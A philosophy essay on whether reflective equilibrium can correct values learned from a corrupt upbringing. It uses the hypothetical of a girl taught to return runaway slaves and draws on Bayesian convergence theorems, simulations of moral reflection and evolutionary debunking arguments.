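Mara doesn't need to start with many good values. In the formal model, two extra judgments about the suffering of slaves were enough to save V2 after the elders narrowed their teaching, and three were enough in the hard version. The case of the witnesses also supports this, since judgments only slightly better than chance can add up to strong evidence if there are enough of them and they are independent.

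How many sound values Mara starts with matters less than what they are about. If the only good value her elders left her is that nobody should part a mother from her baby, she will spare the runaways who have small children with them and return the rest. A broad principle such as equal treatment for equals won't be enough either, since she can still deny that slaves are her equals. To correct V1, she needs a sound value that applies to slaves in general, and enough true beliefs about slaves to see that it applies to them.

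It also has to last long enough to be useful. The model that saved V2 counted every commitment equally, and none of them faded. A real Mara would have two or three memories of the barn to set against a preacher who adds to his case every week.

### A learner with fixed principles

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested what happens when a learner keeps a few principles that no teacher can change. They built a program that learns rules from its teachers' statements and adopts a rule once the evidence for it is strong enough. They gave one version five moral principles. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. This version applies its principles first and follows its teachers only when the principles give no answer. If the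 teachers say that kicking dogs is good, it still classifies kicking a dog as wrong, because its database lists kicking as a kind of harm and a dog as something that kicking can harm.

Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of wrongdoing, 109 of them distinct, from psychological studies of moral development. Some described moral wrongs, such as hitting people, and others described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. They then reversed all the teaching, telling the learner that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were both obligatory. A good learner should resist the lesson about hitting and accept the one about fingers, since table manners can reasonably differ from place to place.

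| What the correct answer rested on | Correct with the principles | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| A moral prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| A moral obligation | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Local convention | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The version without principles accepted every input. The version with principles got 28 of the 34 moral cases right, and in 26 of those it also relied on the right principle. Its one mistake about conventions was to treat talking back to a teacher as a kind of harm.

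The program succeeds partly by design, because testimony can never outweigh its principles. Olson and Forbus also added missing concepts to the database by hand, and when the original studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, they chose the label that matched the principles. The more informative result is which cases the five principles did and did not cover.

They stopped at obligations for a logical reason. A prohibition on harm covers every particular way of harming someone, but a duty to help does not require every way of helping. The program therefore had no way to reject a lesson such as "you should not help someone that is injured". V2 has the same weakness if its only content is that relieving pain is good. If Mara kept "causing pain is wrong" instead, she would stop turning runaways in, but she might still leave the woman with the baby standing in the road.

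The program's teachers were also less thorough than Mara's. They reversed what was good and bad but did not change the facts. If the database had not listed slaves among those whom an act can harm, the prohibition on harm would not have protected them, which is roughly Mara's situation in the hard version. The researchers also chose the principles. If Mara's elders chose which of her values to fix in place, they would choose V3, and that value would resist correction just as well.

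### What a link between coherence and accuracy assumes

There is some evidence that making answers more coherent can make them more accurate, even when nobody says which ones are right. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer sets of 100 school math problems and then repeatedly revise its answers in light of one another. With the best setting, the share of correct answers rose from about 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds. Qiu and colleagues present this as support for reflective equilibrium because it links coherence to truth.

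They measure the coherence of a set of answers by how probable the model finds the whole set:

- Coherence = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + … and so on for the rest

Coherence here always means coherence relative to a particular starting point, or prior. Qiu and colleagues are clear that the correction comes from this prior, because the model already contains the information about which answers are right before it starts revising. Presumably it got that information from training on a good deal of correct arithmetic.

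Their mathematical results make the dependence exact. Suppose someone supplies the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, and the learner picks the set of answers that best balances agreement with those against coherence. Then, except with probability δ, its accuracy over all the questions is at least

- 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2B + log₂ e

B is the number of bits needed to describe the fully correct set of answers using the prior, so it is large when the truth looks improbable from the starting point. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a B of 10 guarantees at least 77 percent accuracy. If B is 400, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, for unlikely bad outcomes, a bound of this general kind is best when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They warn that this is a worst-case guarantee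 and that they have not directly compared their approach with its alternatives.

For Mara, N would be the number of moral questions to which someone had given her the right answer, and B would measure how strange the moral truth looks to someone with her upbringing. The worse her upbringing, the larger B is, and the more correct answers she would need to be given before coherence could guarantee anything.

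The experiments also suggest that a learner can pursue coherence too far. In early runs, the model's answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, and Qiu and colleagues suspect it was settling on answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. They reduced the problem by mixing in answers drawn from the model's original starting point. That works when the starting point is fairly good, so it may not help Mara, who starts from V1, V2 and V3.

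## Whether different starting points lead to the same place

Mara's bad start would matter much less if enough reflection led everyone to the same place. Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium and left the question open. Knight distinguishes two ways there could be more than one. A single person might reach different equilibria depending on how her reflection happens to go, or several people might all follow the method properly and still disagree.

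Rawls accepted that one person's result could depend on the judgments she starts with and on the "course of reflection itself". Mara already faced this problem in the formal model, where some of her choices were coin tosses. The order in which she considers things could also matter. Suppose a widow tells her how the family was ruined when its slaves ran away, and the next day Mara sees the slave catchers bring back the woman with the baby. She may judge the woman's return less harshly than if she had seen it first. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

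Knight replies that people who know about these effects can compensate for them. Mara could go through the cases in both orders and distrust any judgment that changes. But this check would reveal only influences that vary with the order, and her upbringing favors V1 in either order.

Critics have accused the method of relativism because, in the version with several people, each person's view seems justified only for that person. T. M. Scanlon answers that Mara doesn't have to accept someone's equilibrium as justified just because that person was careful. He says she should find out where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. Suppose she does this with a Quaker from across the river and finds that they disagree about whether the elders are good judges of slavery. When they both return to that step, Mara applies V3 and concludes that she was right, while the Quaker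 concludes that Mara was wrong.

If people can find no fault with either of two conflicting equilibria, Scanlon would call both views equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism. That seems fine for a disagreement about how much people owe their parents, but it is harder to accept when one of the views supports returning a person to slavery. It is a separate question whether lasting disagreement would also count against the existence of a moral truth.

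### How evidence can make a starting point matter less

On factual matters, people who start far apart often come to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. Bayesian epistemology, which represents beliefs as credences, offers an explanation. Its central rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents in a simple form, is that a person who learns some evidence should set her new credence in a claim equal to her old credence in the claim given that evidence. For a claim that is either true or false, Bayes' theorem turns this into a multiplication:

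- New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose two farmers disagree about whether the bridge upriver is down. One starts at even odds, and the other at a million to one against. Travelers arrive separately, and the farmers agree that each is right 80 percent of the time, so each report that the bridge is down multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After ten such reports, the first farmer's odds are about a million to one that it is down, and the second farmer's are about even. After ten more, the second farmer is also at about a million to one. The first is now at about a trillion to one, but neither will try to cross. Bayesians say that the priors, the credences the farmers held before the evidence arrived, have washed out.

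Evidence can't raise a prior of 0, because 0 multiplied by anything is still 0. If the second farmer had given no credence to the bridge being down, he would have to conclude that all twenty travelers were mistaken, and then that the next twenty were too. Similarly, someone who has never thought of a claim has no credence in it to multiply. In the hard version of her case, Mara may never have considered that a slave's pain could matter as much as her own.

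A credence of exactly 1 is out of reach for a related reason: it corresponds to infinite odds. Ordinary evidence has some chance of turning up even if the claim is false, so it multiplies the odds by a finite number, and no finite series of such multiplications makes finite odds infinite. Only evidence that could not have occurred if the claim were false would do that, and neither testimony nor a feeling in a barn is like that. If epistemic certainty requires a credence of 1, Mara can't reach it in this way about any moral question she starts out unsure of. She may still reach practical certainty, as the farmers did about the bridge.

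It would be bad for her to have started with a credence of 1 in V1, the view her elders taught her, because no evidence could then correct her if V1 is false.

### The convergence theorems

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Two agents, P and Q, each start with a probability for every way an endless series of observations could go, then watch the same series and update on each observation. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, sets out its condition in two stages. If Q gives probability 0 to everything that P gives probability 0, then with probability 1 according to Q, their predictions about the entire future of the series merge, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks toward zero. If the reverse also holds, their predictions merge with probability 1 according to P too.

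*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the condition more plainly as agreement among the agents on what events are possible. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the theorem as saying that all rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

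People can easily be too opinionated without noticing. Suppose one gambler is sure a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and another is sure it lands heads 50 percent of the time. The first gives probability 0 to the share of heads settling at 50 percent in the long run, and the second gives this probability 1. After a million tosses, they will still disagree about the next one exactly as they did at the start. Yet both may seem open-minded, because neither rules out any particular run of tosses, however long.

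Merging is convergence to agreement. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a result that also covers convergence to truth. Their agent assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and learns, one at a time, whether each item on an endless list of evidence sentences is true. For any two possible worlds, some item on the list must be true in one and false in the other. Then, with probability 1 by her own prior, her credence in any sentence of the language approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Two agents who give probability 0 to the same sentences will also come to agree.

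These are strong results, but "by her own prior" is a large qualification. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes two Bayesian agents who meet the condition as certain that shared information will resolve their disagreement. Being certain here means only having a credence of 1, which someone with a badly corrupted prior can have too. In an example from Belot (2013), an agent sees the digits of a binary number one at a time and tries to work out whether the number is rational. Whatever her prior, infinitely many sequences would keep her from ever converging to the truth. Her prior gives all those sequences together a probability of 0, so the theorem still holds, and she would remain sure of succeeding even while she was failing.

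Neither theorem sets a deadline, either. Mara has one lifetime, and the woman in the barn has until the slave catchers arrive.

*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) proposes convergentist Bayesianism, the view that a person's credences should converge to the truth as evidence comes in, and that she should choose her prior with that in mind. The view treats this norm as basic rather than derived from other norms. It would help Mara by giving her a reason not to start with a credence of 0 that V1 is false. But it won't be enough if the evidence she can get would look the same whether V1 was true or false, which might be the case for much of the evidence in a corrupted environment.

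### Twenty informants

Suppose Mara sets aside what she was taught and gives V1 even odds. She then asks twenty people whether returning runaways is good. Fourteen say yes and six say no. She assumes that each person is right 80 percent of the time and that they formed their views independently. Each yes multiplies her odds by 4 and each no divides them by 4. The six noes cancel six of the yeses, leaving eight, so her odds for V1 become 4 to the 8th power, or 65,536 to 1.

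V1 is false, but Mara's arithmetic is correct, and the answers give her little reason to doubt her assumptions. If V1 were true and her informants were right 80 percent of the time, she should expect about sixteen yeses. The chance of getting exactly fourteen would be about 11 percent, compared with less than two in a million if V1 were false.

She might have been wrong to treat the answers as independent. Suppose the fourteen who said yes are townspeople who all got their answer from the elders, and the six who said no are travelers who each made up their own minds. Then she has only one independent yes and six independent noes. Her odds become 4 to the 5th power, or 1,024 to 1, against V1, even though the same twenty answers would favor V1 if they were all independent.

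Independence isn't her only problem. Suppose that the informants are independent after all, but Mara is no longer sure how good they are. She thinks that either all of them are right 70 percent of the time or all of them are right only 30 percent of the time, and she gives the first possibility a credence of 0.9. She still starts at even odds on V1. There are now four possibilities to keep track of:

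| Possibility | Chance that an informant affirms V1 | Credence before asking | Credence after 14 of 20 affirm V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 is true, informants right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.899 |
| V1 is true, informants right 30% of the time | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| V1 is false, informants right 70% of the time | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| V1 is false, informants right 30% of the time | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.100 |

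Her credence in V1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 and stays there, even if she asks two thousand people and fourteen hundred say yes. The extra answers rule out the two middle rows more firmly, but they can't help her choose between the first and the last, because seven in ten informants will affirm V1 whether it is true and they are good judges or it is false and they are bad judges. She favors the first row only because she started with a credence of 0.9 that her informants are right 70 percent of the time. That credence is still 0.9 afterward, so she learns nothing about their reliability either.

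Suppose a runaway hears the same answers. She also begins at even odds on V1, but she gives the informants only a 0.1 chance of being good judges. Her credence in V1 falls to about 0.1 and stays there. She and Mara rule out none of the four possibilities, so they meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition and, as the theorem implies, come to agree almost perfectly about what the next informant will say. But the theorem covers only predictions of what they will observe, and they never observe whether V1 is true. Gaifman and Snir's result doesn't apply, because the informants' answers can't distinguish the first row from the last.

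Mara therefore needs a different kind of evidence. She could test her informants on moral questions to which she has independently supported answers. Suppose she asks six such questions, each to a different person, and five of the answers are wrong. Bad judges are 7/3 times as likely as good ones to answer wrongly, so after four more wrong answers than right ones, her odds that the informants are good judges fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.3 to 1. Her credence in V1 falls with them to about 0.23, a larger change than two thousand answers of the other kind could produce.

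The test can also mislead Mara. Her neighbors may well be good judges of nearly everything except slavery, including promises, kindness and the care of the sick. If her six questions were about those subjects, her neighbors would pass, and she would trust them more about V1. The questions have to be close enough to V1 that whatever distorts the town's view of slavery would also distort its answers to them.

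### Why moral reflection might do worse

Kelly and McGrath draw on the Bayesian literature to argue that reflective equilibrium need not lead people to agree. They point out that people can agree only if each of them first reaches a single result, and they think even this wouldn't be enough, because people begin from different judgments. One might reasonably object to a method that people can follow without mistakes and still never come closer to agreement.

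The comparison with Bayesian updating makes convergence look less likely in ethics. In the convergence theorems, agents with different priors come to agree because they all receive the same evidence from outside. In reflective equilibrium, a person's own considered judgments largely play the role of evidence. When Mara and the Quaker look at the woman with the baby, they see the same events, but one of them counts "returning her is good" as data and the other counts "returning her is wicked".

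Even when two learners share evidence, they may disagree about what it supports. A sermon against slavery moves the Quaker's friends away from V1, but the same sermon may move Mara toward V1 after the elders' warning about envious outsiders. The farmers could agree about the bridge because they agreed that a traveler's report made it more likely to be down. If the second farmer had believed that travelers usually lie about bridges, every report would have moved their beliefs further apart.

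Reflection also leaves more choices open than conditionalization, which allows only one new credence given a prior and some evidence. When someone's principle conflicts with her judgment about a case, she can usually change either one. If she rejects the judgment, she in effect discards a piece of evidence.

This contrast is only partial, because wide reflective equilibrium includes facts, arguments and theories that people can share, and almost everyone starts out disliking pain. Mara and the Quaker have some common data, though it may not concern what they disagree about.

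### Ten agents who never talk

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built their simulation to find out how much people would need to have in common for reflection to bring them to the same equilibrium. They think Kelly and McGrath put too much blame on starting points, and that the method itself can make people's views diverge.

Each case in the simulation has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which another case may differ and still fall under the rule. There are 128 possible rules, excluding trivial ones that cover every case or none, so two agents with randomly chosen rules would match less than 1 percent of the time.

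For some cases, the agent has an intuition that she should accept or reject the case. She takes the cases one at a time. If she has no intuition about a case, or her intuition agrees with her rule, she follows the rule. If they conflict, she can drop the intuition, postpone the case, change her tolerance, or move to a different central case. She never reopens a case she has decided, and when a postponed case comes back, she no longer has an intuition about it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose these restrictions to make it easier for the method to succeed. Since the restrictions guarantee that every agent reaches an equilibrium, and no rule in the simulation is more correct than another, the simulation tests only whether agents come to agree with one another.

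Mara's case shows how the choices can combine. Suppose she is working out when it is wrong to return a runaway, and she considers whether the runaway is a woman, has a small child, is hurt, is hungry, and begs not to go back. Her central case has all five features, and her tolerance allows one difference, so her rule forbids return in 6 of the 32 possible cases. Then she meets a hurt and hungry man, with no child, who begs her not to send him back. Her rule permits returning him because he differs from the central case in two features, but returning him seems wrong to her.

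She can widen her tolerance to two differences, and her rule will then cover 16 cases. Or she can keep the tolerance and change the central case as little as possible. The rule will cover the man in front of her if she changes the central case to either a man with a small child or a woman without a child. Each of these two new rules covers six cases, but they have only two in common. If one copy of Mara chose the first of these and another chose the second, they would disagree about eight kinds of runaway after considering one conflict, even though each had followed the method correctly.

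Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents. When the agents started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average, which is almost no agreement. The best results for these groups were worse than the worst results for groups whose agents all started with the same rule.

Agents who started with the same rule also drifted apart as they reflected. They drifted further when they had more intuitions, because each intuition was another chance for a conflict they could resolve in different ways. Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance stayed closer together than agents who mostly changed their central case, since there are fewer ways to adjust a tolerance. But some of the agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance started with a low one, met a series of cases they wanted to reject, and tightened their rule until nothing satisfied it, including its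 own central case.

Agreement became common only when the agents shared all of the following:

- the starting rule
- the tendency to resolve conflicts in a particular way
- a ranking of which features of a case matter most
- the proportion of cases about which they had intuitions
- the order in which they considered the cases

Even then, agents who chose their strategies at random often diverged. Baumgaertner and Lassiter call it extremely unlikely that real people would share so much. They also gave the intuitions a pattern, so that only cases with a certain feature seemed acceptable. This is roughly what we might expect if people could all dimly sense the same moral fact. The pattern helped agents converge when they had intuitions about roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer, but made no noticeable difference when they had more.

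Baumgaertner and Lassiter tried a looser measure, in case the first was too strict to detect agents who nearly agreed. It also counted rules as overlapping when they had similar central cases and the same tolerance, but most groups still didn't overlap.

The simulation probably underestimates how readily people in general would agree, because its agents never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that agents who did would agree much sooner. They give the examples of judges, who have to rule consistently with earlier decisions, so that each decision limits the next judge's options, and of teachers who present a thought experiment and tell the class which answer most philosophers accept. These practices produce agreement, but so do Mara's elders, so agreement alone doesn't show that a moral view is right.

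### Fewer places to end up

Later simulations with the formal model that Beisbart and colleagues published in 2021 give somewhat more reason for hope. They started pairs of agents from different random commitments about the same seven sentences. When each agent in a pair could reach only one full equilibrium, the two reached the same one about a quarter of the time. The share of pairs whose commitments one person could hold together without contradiction rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end, although the process made a few initially compatible pairs incompatible.

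Simplicity probably explains most of this. The model rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles, and there are few such theories, so agents who look for them tend to reach the same ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents don't prefer simple rules, and nothing else makes them converge. But a simple theory need not be true, and V3, the theory that what the elders call good is good, is about as simple as a moral theory can be.

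The simulations also covered every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of logical links between the sentences. An agent can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, which allows 2,186 starting points, excluding the empty one. Typically about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they ended in only about 22 different final positions. But in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in at least one final position and rejected in at least one other. These figures may not carry over to other settings. Freivogel and Cacean found that results from models of this family depend so much on the details of the setup that they declined to draw general conclusions about how well the models perform.

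People may not need the same equilibrium to agree on what to do. In his later work, Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and moral philosophies could each endorse the same political principles for their own reasons. He said a society is in full reflective equilibrium when everyone's wide reflective equilibrium includes those principles. Rawls did not examine in detail when this would be possible. Lohse (2023) uses the 2021 model to investigate it in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*.

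Something similar could happen with V1. Three people might agree to stop returning runaways for different reasons: the Quaker because slavery is a sin, a doctor in Mara's town because he has to treat the injuries afterward, and a farmer because he resents paying the slave catchers. Their agreement would help the runaways greatly, but the farmer would have learned nothing about V1, and he might change his mind if the slave catchers lowered their fee.

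### Basins of attraction

The 22 final positions can be thought of as equilibria, the mathematical term for states where a process settles. Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which reflection leads to it, much as rain that falls anywhere in one valley runs down to the same lake. If the correct moral view has a broad basin, people can start with quite distorted values and still reach it, but if the basin is narrow, only people who are already nearly right will.

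*A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* observes that we don't know which picture fits any actual person. Her judgments might settle in different places depending on the order in which she considers the arguments, or they might never settle and wander among several basins as she returns to earlier arguments. The note therefore concludes that it is unjustified to speak of "the" reflective equilibrium that someone would eventually reach.

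Writers on AI safety have used the same picture. Some hope that an AI system built to serve people's preferences would correct its own mistakes about those preferences, so it would only have to start out roughly right. But the people it serves may have distorted values themselves. Their values would then need a broad basin too, and it isn't obvious that they have one.

A basin can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. Mara can recover from a false low-level value fairly easily if her other values conflict with it, as V2 conflicts with V1 in the original version of her case. Recovering from a bad higher-level value is probably harder, since she uses it to decide what counts as an improvement. Someone who has no interest in hearing arguments against her views, or who admires people for never doubting theirs, may keep a false low-level value even if it is her only one. In the formal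 model, a single remark from the elders was enough to move Mara out of the basin where she gives up V1.

The evidence a person can get also affects how broad a basin is. When Mara could only ask informants about V1, her final credence depended on her initial trust in them. A trust of 0.9 led to a credence of 0.9, and a trust of 0.6 would have led to 0.6. Each starting point led to a different final credence, so the truth had almost no basin. But suppose her informants are right only 30 percent of the time, and she can keep testing them with good check questions. Any initial trust between 0 and 1 then falls toward 0, and her credence in V1 falls with it. The basin is now nearly as broad as possible, although Mara is no wiser or more open-minded than before.

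A moral view has a broad basin if people who start from very different values end up holding it. To show that a view has one, researchers would have to vary people's starting values and the order in which they encounter cases and arguments, and keep them from copying each other. In a modest version of this study, researchers could record the moral views of people from different backgrounds, predict how each person's views would change, give them months to reflect separately, and then compare the results. They couldn't repeat the study with the same person from the same starting point, because people can't forget what they have experienced and start again.

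Even a clear result would show only that people can reach the view from many different starting points, which is also true of some false views. In the hard version of Mara's case, she could return to V3 even after making two new judgments about slaves' pain.

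## Finding out that one's values came from a bad source, and checking them against experience

One summer Mara stays with relatives across the river and gets to know a Quaker girl her own age, who is as careful and kind as she is but thinks V1 is wicked. Mara realizes that if she had grown up in that girl's house, she would think so too. She has learned nothing new about runaways, but this realization might still give her a reason to doubt what she believes about them.

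### "You only believe that because of your upbringing"

The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a milder experience of the same kind. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which hold because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen, whom Vavova quotes in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), found this disturbing because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

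*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the general form of the argument behind this worry. In Mara's case it runs:

- Mara's upbringing explains why she believes V1, and it would have led her to believe V1 whether or not V1 was true.
- Anyone who learns that she would believe something whether or not it was true should stop believing it.
- So Mara should stop believing V1.

Even if this works, it doesn't show that V1 is false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, use the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that the belief came from a pill. She should conclude that she has no good basis for the belief, but the trees might grow there anyway. (One species does.)

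More seriously, the argument applies equally to the Quaker girl. She learned from her parents that returning runaways is wicked, and if they had taught her the opposite, she would have believed that. So if Mara has to give up V1, the girl has to give up her opposition to slavery, and both have to give up V2, which their parents also taught them. Most people's moral views, including the correct ones, began this way.

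Ronald Dworkin thought that people in this position could count themselves lucky that their upbringing had led them to the right view. But Mara could say the same about V1. Vavova objects that if someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine, she ought to doubt that belief, however lucky she feels.

Mara's upbringing seems to give her a reason to distrust V1 that she would have had even if she had never crossed the river. Vavova reads White's *You just believe that because* as claiming that a belief's origin is troubling only because it raises some other worry, usually that sensible people disagree. On this view, Mara should think about the Quaker girl's opinion and forget about her own childhood. Vavova replies that a bad origin can be troubling even when nobody disagrees, as it would be if a dictator had brainwashed everyone in the same way. This seems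 right, and the example describes Mara's town fairly well.

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) argues that some of these worries disappear if the same evidence can support more than one rational response. A person could then keep her own view while accepting that someone with a different upbringing was just as rational. Vavova reports that Schoenfield doesn't extend this reassurance to Cohen, whose discovery may give him reason to think he broke his own standards of reasoning. The argument wouldn't offer much reassurance about V1 either, because the people Mara returns would not be helped by her being rational.

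### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Vavova's own proposal starts from a hypothetical experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, that everyone who received the cues reached the conclusion you did, and that they can't tell you which half you were in.

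A rough calculation shows how much this should matter. Suppose you began at even odds and that people who read the data without the cues get the right answer 80 percent of the time. Before the email, your credence that the therapy works should be 0.8. After it, you have to take into account that you might have reached this conclusion anyway:

- If the therapy works, the chance that you would conclude that it does is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9.
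- If it doesn't work, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

Your credence should therefore fall to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), which is 0.6. If you knew that you had received the cues, it should fall back to 0.5. Mara is close to this second case, since her elders would almost certainly have taught her V1 even if it was false.

Vavova concludes that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments that led her to it. Vavova rejects a more demanding rule, on which a person must revise unless she has good independent reason to think she is right. Nobody could follow that rule for long. For example, people have no independent reason to trust their senses as a whole, because any check would use at least one of them.

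The modest rule helps to separate Mara from the Quaker girl. Suppose Mara learns that the elders own most of the town's slaves, drove out a preacher who disagreed with them, and were wrong when they said runaways poison wells. She can recognize this without relying on V1, and it gives her reason to think her teachers would have got the matter wrong. When the Quaker girl looks into her upbringing, she finds that her parents gained nothing from what they taught her and lost several customers because of it. Both girls got their beliefs from their parents, but only Mara has found a good reason to doubt what she was taught.

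The rule is less helpful to someone whose upbringing was worse. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has no way to judge whether he is likely to be wrong, so the rule doesn't require him to revise anything. Suppose everything Mara believes about evidence and trust similarly rests on V3, her principle that what the elders call good is good. She would have no independent way to judge the elders, so the rule would let her keep V3. Vavova may be right that a person in this position can't rationally do any better, but then thorough corruption is harder to correct than partial corruption.

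### How much to set aside

Suppose Mara finds good reason to distrust the elders about V1. She could set aside V1 and keep the rest of her values, but the elders taught her those too. Her views about property, obedience and who deserves pity may be equally tainted, and she might easily rebuild V1 from them. Vavova points out in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that when someone's basic moral beliefs are suspect, so is anything she infers from them.

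If Mara instead set aside every moral belief she has, she could no longer tell that her elders had misled her, because she would have no beliefs about what is right to compare with their teaching. Vavova compares this to being asked whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing. If you know nothing about what is in either box, you can't say that the contents probably differ.

Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents a dilemma for anyone who uses the origins of morality to argue for moral skepticism. If people may rely on some of their moral beliefs, they can use those to correct the others, and if they may not rely on any, they can't get evidence that they are mistaken. Skepticism doesn't follow in either case. Vavova says this doesn't show that our moral beliefs are true, only that this kind of argument hasn't given us reason to think they are mostly false.

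This is a good defense against skepticism, but it doesn't help Mara choose which value to rely on. She can correct V1 if she relies on V2, that relieving pain is good, but she will confirm V1 if she relies on V3. Nothing in the dilemma favors V2. In the hard version of her case, V2 leaves out the pain of slaves, so she can't correct V1 even if she relies on V2.

Vavova offers a useful rule of thumb that the more an argument of this kind would debunk, the weaker it is likely to be. She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne agrees with you about other moral and political matters, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a psychopath, disagrees about every moral question. Anne's disagreement should worry you most, because you share enough for her to show you a mistake. So Mara should probably limit her doubts to what the elders taught her about slaves, and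 hold on to what she knows about evidence and how to treat a neighbor.

One of Vavova's examples shows how a narrow doubt of this kind can work. Studies have found that people reading job applications tend to prefer candidates with stereotypically white names, even when the applications are otherwise identical. An employer who learns this has reason to distrust his own rankings. He doesn't need a theory of where the bias came from, because he already believes that names shouldn't count, whereas Mara doesn't yet believe that being a slave shouldn't count.

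### When the bad source is evolution

Everyone's values have at least one source that wasn't directed at moral truth. The best-known argument from this fact is Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street claims that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. If we had evolved as lions did, she suggests, males would feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and the mother would soon warm to the killer. Darwin had similarly remarked that if people were raised like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

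Street asks moral realists how evolution's influence on our values relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct, like reaching Bermuda in a boat that goes wherever the wind and tides push it. If there is a relation, realists have to explain it, perhaps by saying that our ancestors did better because they could recognize moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should feed their children left more descendants, which would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct. She concludes that realism is false, since she finds it absurd to think that we have no moral knowledge.

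Vavova's reconstruction of the argument doesn't assume realism. It can be shortened to four claims:

- Evolution influenced our moral beliefs, and it favors beliefs that help creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not they are true.
- The true moral beliefs and the helpful ones come apart.
- So an unreliable process influenced our moral beliefs.
- So our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

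The argument depends on the claim that true beliefs and helpful ones differ. Showing that evolution didn't select beliefs for being true isn't enough, because that also applies to beliefs about cliffs and tigers. A creature with false beliefs about tigers tends to get killed, so in that case the true beliefs and the helpful ones are largely the same.

Many realists answer that evolution pushed some of our moral beliefs toward the truth, as it did our beliefs about tigers. David Enoch argues that survival is good, so a process that pushes creatures toward valuing survival pushes them toward a truth. Knut Skarsaune argues similarly from the claim that pain is bad, and Erik Wielenberg from the claim that creatures like us have rights. Philosophers call these "third-factor" replies because a third thing, such as the goodness of survival, connects the moral beliefs evolution favors to the moral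 truths.

Street thinks these replies assume what is in question. Vavova compares them to a patient's reply when his optometrist says he may be colorblind. The patient points at a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him. But she also thinks Street's argument needs moral assumptions, because a person must have some idea of which moral beliefs are true to say that the helpful ones differ from them.

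Realists have other replies. Several philosophers, including Shafer-Landau in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, think the argument would also undermine many beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. He and Terence Cuneo have also argued that a few substantive moral claims are true because of what moral concepts mean, so someone who denied all of them would not be talking about morality. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that the central claim of these arguments is plausible on one reading but false on the reading that would threaten moral knowledge. According to *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, nobody has the evidence to decide between debunking and non-debunking accounts of how morality evolved, though this uncertainty may support a kind of skepticism.

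*Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking* defends the debunking argument against the natural objection that people can reason their way past what evolution gave them. Mara's case gives some reason to side with the debunkers, because when she reasoned from values her elders had chosen, she sometimes reached a tidier version of their conclusions.

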